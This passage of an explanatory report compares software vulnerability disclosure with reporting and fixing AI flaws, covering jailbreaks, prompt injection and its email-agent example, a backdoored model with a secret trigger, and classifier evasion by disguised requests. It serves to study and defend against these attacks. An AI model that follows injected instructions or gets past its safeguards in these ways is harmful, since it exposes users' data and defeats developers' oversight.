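# Reporting and Fixing Flaws in AI Systems: Vulnerability Disclosure and Bug Bounties Compared with Software Security

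## How are flaws in ordinary software reported and fixed?

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets an attacker break its confidentiality (read what they should not), integrity (change what they should not) or availability (stop it working). Nearly all software has vulnerabilities, and outsiders find many of them. Since the late 1980s, the software industry has developed a routine for handling these discoveries, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and the details become public once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

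People who test AI models have begun to ask for the same arrangement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, called it the standard AI should aim for. Whether it can work for AI depends on what the process requires, which is easiest to see by following a single software bug.

### One bug, from discovery to update

In an invented example, a small company called Larch sells a file server that doctors' surgeries run on their own machines. A security researcher testing version 4.2 finds that a request with a malformed file name returns files from outside the shared folder, and that the server requires no password. On a surgery's machine, those files would include patients' letters.

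CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls the researcher the finder, Larch the vendor and the surgeries deployers. CERT/CC is the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors when they need help. The guide divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

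The researcher looks for a security contact on Larch's website. She sends a short description, the version number and a proof of concept, which is a small test that triggers the bug. Larch should reply within two or three business days, based on *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. CISA also tells vendors to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them.

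The next step is triage, which means sorting real and urgent reports from the rest. AI-written reports are now putting this step under strain. Larch's engineers run the researcher's test on a clean copy of version 4.2 and get the same result. They try older versions, find that the bug goes back to 3.8, and put the repair ahead of the feature they were building.

The case gets harder when they trace the mistake to a library, a piece of shared code that another company has also built into its backup product. The researcher knows nobody there, so she turns to CERT/CC, which may decline if a bug is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the companies and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt to reach them, or on another date negotiated with the researcher. CERT/CC helps test the patch and, where it can, shares it privately with companies whose products contain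 the faulty code. If a vendor never replies, CERT/CC still publishes, after trying to warn the other affected companies and sending a reminder.

The private period is called the embargo. CISA warns that an embargo with many members is more likely to leak, and that a long one gives attackers time to find the same bug independently. Larch finishes its patch in five weeks. The researcher reruns her test on the new version, 4.3, and this time it returns nothing.

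By now several organisations are discussing the bug and need one name for it. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each software vulnerability a number, consisting of the letters CVE, a year and further digits. The CVE Program, which keeps the list, authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign numbers within a set scope. Many CNAs are vendors that number the bugs in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign a number. If Larch is a CNA, that is probably Larch. If no affected vendor is a CNA, CERT/CC assigns the number. The server and the backup product share the faulty code, so they share a number. If the researcher had found two mistakes that Larch could repair independently, each should have had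 its own number.

On the agreed day, the companies publish advisories, and CERT/CC and the researcher may publish theirs. A good advisory lists the affected versions, the cause, the fix and any sign that attackers have already used the bug. Whoever assigned the CVE number sends a record to the CVE List. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, then publishes its own entry. NIST's analysts have traditionally added severity scores and lists of affected products to these entries.

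These records also use two abbreviations that newcomers often confuse with CVE numbers, which identify individual bugs. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a catalogue of types of mistake. Larch's bug and thousands of unrelated ones belong to CWE-22, which covers programs that let a file name lead outside the folder it should stay in. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether an attack works over a network and whether the attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Larch's bug might get 7.5. The score describes severity in general, so the risk may be lower for a surgery that keeps its server off the internet.

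The surgeries still have to install version 4.3, and some will take months. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for bugs in widely used software, has observed that attackers analyze patches to learn what they fixed. Releasing a fix can therefore help attackers target people who haven't installed it.

### How the compromise came about

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, began spreading across the early internet. Within hours it had hit about 6,000 of some 60,000 connected computers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's estimate. Nobody had the job of responding. According to *Computer Security* in Communications of the ACM, two computer scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, led the reaction over 72 chaotic hours and then recommended a permanent team. CERT, the forerunner of today's CERT/CC,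 opened at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November.

CERT became a clearing house for bug reports, and at first it published nothing until the vendor had a fix. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the security specialist Bruce Schneier writes that vendors then had no reason to hurry, some threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and many bugs stayed open for years. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing everything they knew, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq and sometimes with working attack code. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, traces how the hackers of the 1990s made this practice respectable and became employable themselves over a decade.

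Vendors also had reasonable objections to full disclosure. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reported that the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski once gave Microsoft 24 hours' notice before publicising a hole in Internet Explorer that could let an attacker read and write files. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called full disclosure "information anarchy". He pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that exploited bugs after researchers had shown how those bugs worked.

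Schneier replied that attackers sometimes know about a bug for months or years before the vendor does, and that only publicity gets it fixed. He pictured the danger from a bug as a curve that rises as more people learn of the bug, jumps when someone writes an easy attack tool, and falls, though never to zero, once a patch appears. Both camps wanted to shrink the area under that curve, but they disagreed about whether secrecy or publicity would do it. Schneier thought experience had settled the question in favour of publicity, but he gave examples rather than counts. Figures for the other side are also scarce because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out, undisclosed bugs are hidden by definition.

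Schneier preferred to warn the vendor, promise to publish in a few weeks, and keep the promise. Standard practice is now close to this. It is called coordinated disclosure, and it keeps a bug secret for a limited time. It falls between non-disclosure, where the public never hears of the bug, and full disclosure, where the public may hear as soon as the vendor does. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish reports after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period but allows faster publication when attackers are already using a bug and slower publication when the fix requires changing a technical standard.

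For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, and Google Project Zero reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero now gives vendors 90 days to fix a bug, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting it. If the fix arrives within the 90 days, the team withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install it. By July 2025, the team had recorded 2,131 bugs under the 90-day rule and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline, including its short grace period, about 95.5% of the time.

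That record is striking, but it comes from Google's own count and has no control group. Google also concedes that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so a lone researcher may not get the same response. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would keep the 90-day deadline but also publicly name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a bug, without giving details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows the deadline still in use, listing bugs reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

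### Programmes, bounties and safe harbour

In a disclosure programme, a vendor publishes a channel and rules for reporting flaws but does not pay for reports. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) required US federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on software suppliers.

A bug bounty adds money. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, announced one in October 1995 for test versions of Navigator 2.0. Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995) gave the terms: up to $1,000 for a severe security bug, company merchandise for smaller ones, and a prize only for the first person to report each. The idea spread slowly. Mozilla followed nine years later with $500 for a critical bug, according to Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*. Prices moved only when Google joined in 2010 with a top reward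 of $1,337, as Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* tells it. Mozilla went to $3,000 and Google answered with $31,337. (The digits spell "elite" in hacker slang.)

Being paid for a report does not remove the legal risk. Testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking law, and in the United States the Digital Millennium Copyright Act can apply to people who study copy protection. Schneier reported that in 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting video and kept it to himself for fear of prosecution. Intel maintained that the system was still secure. The remedy is safe harbour, a promise by a developer or a rule of law that good-faith research will go unpunished. In CISA's sample wording, the vendor treats research within its policy as authorised and promises not to "recommend or pursue legal action". But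 a vendor can bind only itself. If someone else sues the researcher, the sample wording commits the vendor only to making its authorisation known.

CISA also tells vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who signs one to join a bounty programme may never be allowed to publish the flaws they find.

### The words for AI systems

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it does with an input. If a developer releases open weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A chatbot is a model inside a good deal of ordinary software. An agent is a model that can act through the surrounding software, for instance by browsing the web, running code or sending email.

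Developers fit models with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop them from giving harmful help. A safeguard may be training that teaches the model to refuse, or a classifier, a second program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input, normally from a misbehaving user, that gets a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's. The user is often the victim. For example, when someone asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, one of the messages might induce it to forward private files to a stranger.

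Many failures of AI systems involve no break-in, so researchers needed a broader term than "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is nearly CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but with "security policy" broadened to cover other kinds of harm. A medical chatbot that gives worse advice on doses in Portuguese than in English has a flaw, even though nobody has attacked it. If a patient takes the wrong dose as a result, that is an incident, meaning an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. The CVE Program covers only technical security, so the chatbot's flaw would be hard to fit into its list.

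### What the routine takes for granted

Larch's bug was easy to handle because of conditions that everyone involved could take for granted. Every copy of version 4.2 contained the same code, so a surgery could tell from one line in an advisory whether it was affected. The researcher's test reproduced the bug on Larch's machines as well as her own, and when it no longer did so on 4.3, both sides could see that the patch had worked. The code had an owner who could find and correct the mistake, and surgeries could permanently remove the bug from their machines by installing the new version.

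Flaws in ordinary software can't always be fixed on schedule. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of bugs disclosed in 2018, came from the way processors are designed, and Google Project Zero extended their deadline to 216 days. Some products have no one left to write a patch because the company that made them no longer exists. But Google had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and a system of fixed deadlines can still work with so few exceptions.

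## How does a flaw in an AI model differ from a software bug?

Suppose one of the surgeries that runs Larch's file server also has a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot tells a patient that the daily limit for a painkiller is twice what it really is. The patient's daughter spots the mistake and reports it. Whoever reads the report must decide whether this is a flaw or just one of the errors that every chatbot makes, then reproduce it, then work out why it happened. Larch's engineers could do all of this for a bug in the file server with a short test and a look at the code, but with a chatbot even a competent team can fail at any of these steps.

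### Deciding that something is a flaw

Most programs have a purpose narrow enough that their failures are obvious, and many also have a written specification. Larch, for example, didn't need to be told that a file server should keep strangers out of patients' letters. A language model's developer, by contrast, trains it on a huge range of text and offers it for almost any task that involves words. No document sets out the right response to every request, and people expect some responses to be wrong.

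Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A user who reports that one junk email got through gives the maker almost no useful information, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get junk past the filter. Some outputs, however, are so bad that a developer will not accept even one. Someone has to judge each case that falls between these extremes.

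*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives two harder examples, in which lawyers filed court briefs citing cases that chatbots had invented. Nobody attacked the chatbots, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. The invented cases could be the expected result of a known error rate, or a sign of a deeper problem that the developers should have disclosed. Which one it is depends on what the developers had led lawyers to expect, and that is often unclear for a general-purpose chatbot.

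Reports about bias and harmful content raise their own disputes. Someone who accuses a model of bias may have relied on a biased sample. Cattell and colleagues also point to Facebook's moderation system, whose rules are so complex that outsiders can rarely tell a real violation from an understandable mistake. The company could reject a valid complaint on statistical grounds that nobody else can check, or lose public trust over a complaint that only looks damning.

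Vendors most readily accept reports of AI flaws that fit the older definition of a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. The share in scope was 91% for flaws defined by security goals, 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations, or facts made up by a model. The daughter's report about the painkiller would probably count as a hallucination.

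### Reproducing it

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a correct answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on the next.

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that works 20% of the time, and an engineer at the developer tries it once. He has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and if he is busy he may close the report. If he tries five times, he has a 67% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.8^5). He needs 14 attempts to raise that chance above 95%.

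The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a repair has worked. A jailbreak succeeds 20% of the time, the developer makes a change, and the jailbreak then fails ten times in a row. If the change had done nothing, the jailbreak would still fail all ten times with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the change had cut the success rate to 5%, ten straight failures would happen about 60% of the time. So the developer cannot tell from these tests whether the repair is complete or partial, and some doubt remains about whether the change had any effect.

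To claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below p, the developer needs n failures in a row, where (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. For p = 1%, that takes at least 299 failures, or about 300. In general, n failures with no successes put the upper limit at about 3/n.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 20% | Upper limit on the rate after no successes (95% confidence) |
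|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 3.0% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 1.0% |

Even a 1% success rate for a jailbreak may be too high, because an attacker who automates 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, and the developer should test a repair with as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

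Chance can also make a system look worse than it is. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer to 2% of medical questions, someone who asks it 50 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A screenshot of that answer would be genuine, but it would not be evidence that the error rate is higher than 2%. This is why Cattell and colleagues want reports about models to meet a standard of statistical validity. Nobody asked the researcher who found Larch's bug to meet such a standard.

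These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the system stays the same, and neither is guaranteed. Three hundred failed attempts with one wording of a jailbreak give little assurance that a paraphrase would also fail. Most consumer models also run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version they are using. Once the developer changes the model, an outsider can no longer run the old one to confirm that the flaw existed.

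An attack on a model that handles images may work in the laboratory but fail in actual use. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), criticised published attacks for ignoring practical obstacles such as changing light, noisy data and backup sensors. CSET wanted people who disclose flaws to make more effort to include a working exploit, which for a model means an attack that keeps working under real conditions.

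### Finding the cause

Larch's engineers traced their bug to a mistake in a shared library. The surgery's wrong dose could have come from at least six places:

- The model's weights may encode the wrong limit.
- The training data may have included an outdated leaflet, in which case other models trained on the same leaflet may repeat the error.
- The system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the chatbot's builder gives the model before each conversation, may tell it always to give patients a definite number.
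- Retrieval may have failed. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the model's input, and this one may have fetched the leaflet for a weaker tablet.
- A tool may have misled the model, for instance a dose calculator that returned the limit for two days.
- Ordinary code may have mixed up two patients' conversations.

All six would put the same sentence on the patient's screen, but different people would have to fix them. The company that trained the model controls its weights and data, while the surgery's contractor probably wrote the system prompt and chose the leaflets. The daughter can't tell which of them to contact.

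A flaw in an AI model often has no single cause. The model may be slightly biased towards the wrong number, and the system prompt may make it state that number confidently instead of sending the patient to a pharmacist. Rewriting the prompt might reduce the error from one conversation in twenty to one in five hundred without changing the weights. Whether that removes the flaw or hides it is partly a matter of taste.

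*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024), an earlier version of the flaw disclosure proposal, sorts reports by the type of problem. Infrastructure reports concern the conventional software around a model and can go to whoever maintains that software. Error reports concern mistakes that better training data could correct. Model design failures are harder to handle because an attacker causes them by manipulating the input, better data will not fix them, and all models of a similar type share them. Cattell and Ghosh trace them to 2003, when someone described how to get junk email past a filter called POPFile.

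In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that red teams, the groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it. They worry most about agents, where a failure may emerge only when several components interact, so a tester who examines each component separately could miss it.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

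Cattell and colleagues propose that the developer write the missing specification. Their process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, keeps the outline of the software process but widens what people can report. They call unexpected behaviour a flaw if it falls outside the model's stated intent (what it is for) and scope (where its limits lie). Biased hiring advice and invented court cases can both qualify. This definition is in one respect narrower than Longpre and colleagues' definition, which also covers violations of unwritten policies.

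The developer records the system's intent and scope in an expanded model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses. The card should cover the whole system, including any filters, because a filter may block output that the model would produce on its own. The statement of intent describes the system's purpose and gives measurable targets where it can. One of the proposal's examples is a malware detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones. A customer who reports a single missed virus has not shown a violation of that card, but 30 misses in a representative sample of 100 malicious files almost certainly would show one, since a detector that met its target would hardly ever miss that many by chance.

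Under scope, the developer lists known problems that it cannot or will not fix within the next year. For example, it might state that a language model has no protection against prompt injection.

A submitter then sends the inputs, the outputs and an argument that they violate the card. The vendor checks that the outputs match the claim and decides whether they violate the card. It may ask for more data or reject the sample as unrepresentative. If it accepts the report, an automatic test reruns the examples on later versions of the model, because a flaw that has disappeared may return.

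A submitter who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to an independent panel. In software, a finder whose report the vendor dismisses can publish it and let others test it. Publication settles much less when the claim is about error rates in a system that only the vendor can fully examine. The panel could examine the vendor's confidential data before ruling, without showing it to the submitter. Cattell and colleagues expect the panel to hear few cases, and they acknowledge that taking the final decision away from the vendor departs from how vendors number their own bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, using opaque criteria, which is a reason to want such a panel.

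The weakness of this definition is that when a developer promises little about a model, little of the model's behaviour can count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive model card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's model, which Mistral meant other companies to adapt and build into their products. The same behaviour could be a flaw in one model and not in the other. They try to fix this with a "common use" clause, under which reports about a purpose count once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never listed it. But they don't specify how many people are enough, and they acknowledge that model cards have no standard form. Unless a law or large customers demand precise cards, a cautious company lawyer would have good reason to keep them vague.

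### The trial at DEF CON

Cattell admitted in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper had left out the drawbacks of the process, mostly because nobody had tested it. AI Village, which runs events at the DEF CON hacking conference, hosted a test in Las Vegas in August 2024.

The targets were OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and responses. The organisers wrote a deliberately boastful model card claiming that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard would prevent harmful ones, and they challenged the audience to prove them wrong. Participants had to provide evidence of a failure and show that it was significant and contradicted the card.

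Over two days, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports. The judges paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues, who include several of the judges, do not say how many reports the judges accepted.

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review because they thought the problem insignificant. The most common mistake was to submit one prompt that had produced one harmful answer, which a hacker would normally regard as complete proof and which would have been enough for Larch's bug. The judges already knew that OLMo sometimes failed and wanted evidence of a systematic failure, so they had to review each report as a small scientific argument. The event's software logged every prompt and response, which stopped participants from showing only the failures. Spot checks of those logs found that several submitters' arguments did not match their own data.

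During the first day, the judges changed the rules to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. This kept people interested, but it also led to many submissions of jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce. At the end of the day, the judges excluded jailbreaks from the smaller prize. One security engineer, annoyed first by the rejections and then by the new rule, kept talking to the judges and learned to build a systematic case. He won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

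Another participant, who had a background in policy research, read the card's claim about common uses and asked OLMo for legal advice. OLMo readily gave it, and some of it was wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice, but OLMo answered legal questions just as before. McGregor and colleagues think the new wording makes a repeat of the invented court cases much less likely among responsible users. They offer no measurements to support this, and probably few lawyers read model cards. A developer that can resolve a report by editing the specification has an easier task than Larch, which had to change its product.

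The trial also showed how hard it is to locate a cause. While reading reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking it. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction. Many of the reported jailbreaks therefore resulted at least partly from the organisers' decision about how to connect the two components. Participants could not see that decision, so they could not report it as the cause.

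Other difficulties came from haste, as the organisers had planned the event in three months and combined four pieces of software. Participants had no proper way to label outputs as safe or unsafe, and the automatic scoring was more confusing than helpful. Judging harm was also hard in itself, because it could depend on the user's purpose or on a particular country's law and customs. The judges could consult legal experts, and they suspected that they coped partly because hackers tend to look for similar things. A company with millions of ordinary users would get a wider range of reports.

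The event tested some parts of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure much better than others. It showed that strangers can use a model card to argue about flaws, and that at least some of them can learn to produce statistical evidence within two days. It was a much weaker test of independent adjudication. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, and although volunteers helped participants make their case, McGregor and colleagues describe no outside panel that could overrule the judges.

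### The case for treating AI flaws as software flaws

Some security specialists think that all this makes AI sound more exotic than it is. Lai and Spring wrote for CISA, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, that "AI is a type of software system." CISA argued in *AI Red Teaming* that AI testing belongs within software testing, a field with more than four decades of experience to draw on, and warned AI specialists against recreating methods that already exist. Piao and colleagues describe a related position, that only outcomes matter. On this view, if a command makes a system leak private data, that is a vulnerability, whether the command exploited a database or a language model.

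This view fits some real cases better than others. It fits CVE-2023-29374 very well. That was a bug in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other programs. One component ran code that the model had written, so anyone who could influence the model's output could run commands on the host computer. Programmers have known for decades not to run untrusted text, and the toolkit's maintainers could fix the bug without changing any model.

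Proofpoint's email filter is a more mixed case. It revealed its exact scores, and an attacker who collected enough of them could train a copy of the filter and use it to work out what would get through. Cattell and Ghosh report that the company responded by limiting the information it gave out. Both the leak and the remedy would be familiar to security engineers, but the damage the leak could do depended on how closely the copy matched the original, which is a statistical question.

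The argument is weaker for Cylance's antivirus product, because an antivirus program has an obvious job. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that an attacker could alter malicious files so that Cylance's model classified them as harmless. Nobody had trouble recognising this as a flaw, and CERT/CC published a notice about it. It was still hard to repair, because the fault was in what the model had learned and engineers could not point to a faulty line of code. Cattell and Ghosh class it among the design failures that better data will not fix.

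When prompt injection makes an agent forward private files to a stranger, the outcome fits the ordinary definition of a vulnerability because it breaches confidentiality. But the engineer who receives the report may still need dozens of attempts to reproduce the breach, and may have to choose between changing the model and restricting what the agent can do. OLMo's legal advice fits the software view least, since it involved no attacker and breached no security property.

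The software view is mostly right about components and about consequences that security engineers already recognise, but it helps little when the harm is in the content of an answer. Even Majumdar and colleagues, who want AI testers to learn far more from cybersecurity, concede that its methods may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which houses CERT/CC, has tried to work out how much of software vulnerability management does transfer to AI. Spring and Householder both worked at CERT/CC when they wrote *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021). They imagined giving CVE numbers to flaws in learning algorithms and in trained models, and considered how each stage of vulnerability management would have to change. Spring later co-wrote the CISA article. In 2024 Householder and eight colleagues published a white paper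 on handling actual reports, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. McGregor and colleagues cite the white paper alongside Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to support disclosure procedures designed specifically for AI.

CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* grew out of a study of internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and the institute's staff later recognised that many of the same difficulties affect AI systems. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, McIlvenny, who co-wrote the white paper, said she wanted AI researchers to learn from security specialists, but also to alter any security practices that do not suit AI.

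It is unclear whether most AI flaws are ordinary software flaws, because the available numbers depend on who collects them. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with academic papers and with 320 publicly recorded incidents. The vendors and academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned harmful or false content. CERT/CC's caseload might give a better idea of the mix. The head of CERT told Federal News Network, in *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, that the centre had received numerous AI reports, covering attacks on supply chains and algorithms as well as defects in hardware and software. All were under embargo at the time, so outsiders could not count how many were of each kind.

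## Can a model flaw be fixed, and when is it safe to publish?

Larch took five weeks to fix its file server. After that the researcher could publish, because any surgery that installed version 4.3 was safe from the bug. Suppose she next finds a jailbreak that makes a popular chatbot help people break into computer networks. The chatbot's developer may be able to block her jailbreak by the following evening. But someone else may get past the block with a small change to the wording, and publishing the details may help them do it.

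### Six repairs

To address a flaw, the developer can change the text around the model, the filters that screen it, the model itself, or what people and agents can do with it. The developer can also withdraw the model. The speeds in this table are rough estimates because developers seldom publish how long a repair took.

| Repair | Speed | What it blocks | Cost to legitimate users | Do variants survive? |
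|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The reported attack and some close to it | Some extra refusals | Often |
| Update a classifier | Hours to days | Whatever resembles its training examples | Some harmless requests refused | Close variants mostly fail, new disguises may work |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | A wider range of harmful requests | Extra refusals, and perhaps weaker general ability | Some do |
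| Restrict the interface | Days to weeks | Attacks that need the removed feature | Everyone loses the feature | Only if they can do without it |
| Cut an agent's permissions | Hours to days | Certain kinds of damage | The agent can do less | Yes, but they do less harm |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | All use on the developer's servers | Every request refused | Not until the model returns |

Changing the system prompt is fast because it requires no training, but the model may not follow the new instruction, as the DEF CON judges found with OLMo.

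A classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can retrain it without changing the model. The main drawback is false alarms. If a chatbot receives a million harmless requests a day, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of them blocks 10,000. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of detectors that keep adapting after release, therefore calls for an exceptionally low rate of false alarms. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

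Classifiers do worst against forms of attack that were missing from their training. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, an openly available classifier, which caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of requests disguised in three unfamiliar ways.

Retraining a model can change how it handles requests that look nothing like the reported one. OpenAI says new training methods helped GPT-6 Astra refuse 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose those tests, and Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check whether they work again.

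Retraining can damage a model's other skills. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes retraining Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with a backdoor (a planted weakness that a secret trigger switches on). Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 98.6% to 4.3%, but it also cut the model's score for following instructions from 75% to 61% and its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from 48% to 43%. The researchers already knew a key detail of how the backdoor worked, which a developer often would not. A large company can probably protect its model's other skills better, but it still has to retest them all.

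Restricting an interface takes a feature away from everyone, including people who used it honestly. Developers can reduce this harm by applying different restrictions to different users. OpenAI invites security professionals to apply for models with fewer safeguards, and it makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk. Some legitimate users then avoid refusals, provided the company classifies them correctly.

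Cutting an agent's permissions limits the damage an attack can do, though the attack may still fool the model. If an agent can read email but not send it, a hidden instruction in a message cannot make it send private files to a stranger, but the agent also can't send the replies its owner wants. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI restricted network and tool access in its own work with Astra after early evidence that the model might reach the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks.

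The most drastic way to fix a flawed model is to withdraw it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. All users lost the model, including honest ones.

Some flaws in AI systems can be fixed as quickly as flaws in other software. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes an attack that combined conventional software vulnerabilities with weaknesses in an AI system and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of the report. The fix may have been quick because the attack relied partly on conventional vulnerabilities, and blocking one step of such an attack can be enough to stop it.

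### Blocking a family of jailbreaks after seeing one

A developer that blocks only the exact jailbreak in a report will soon receive reports of variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. In their method, a language model summarises how a successful jailbreak works and writes imitations aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak. The developer then builds a fix from these imitations and a set of harmless requests.

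The team tried five repairs against six kinds of jailbreak, on GPT-4o and two small open models. Retraining the classifier that screened users' requests worked best. After one example of each kind, it cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by 93.6%. About 1.3% of attacks succeeded against the classifier retrained with the imitations, compared with 12% without them.

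The other repairs worked less consistently. A filter that blocked fixed patterns of text did well against the original kinds of jailbreak but much worse against altered ones. Another repair added protective text to each user's request, which is close to changing a system prompt. It beat the retrained classifier when there were no imitations to learn from, but hardly improved when imitations were available, so a developer might use it as a stopgap for the first day.

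All five repairs led the models to refuse more harmless requests. The retrained classifier added the fewest refusals, partly because of how the experiment was designed. Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep its previous refusal rate. They also trained it on harmless requests from the same collection as the test requests, which they acknowledge probably helped. A company whose users ask for different things might see more refusals.

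The experiment also left out the hardest part of the problem, an attacker who studies the repair and looks for a way around it, because the researchers chose the altered jailbreaks in advance. The method depends on someone noticing the first jailbreak, through monitoring or an outsider's report. It suits harms that build up over many conversations, but if a single answer could help someone kill many people, blocking later attempts would come too late.

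Later work has focused on attackers who adapt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two attacks that revise their wording after each refusal, and found that defences that seem strong against fixed attacks become much less reliable. Such attackers learn from every attempt against a defence that doesn't change. The paper proposes a defence that keeps learning from the attacks it meets, which amounts to continuous rapid response.

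### What expert testers still find

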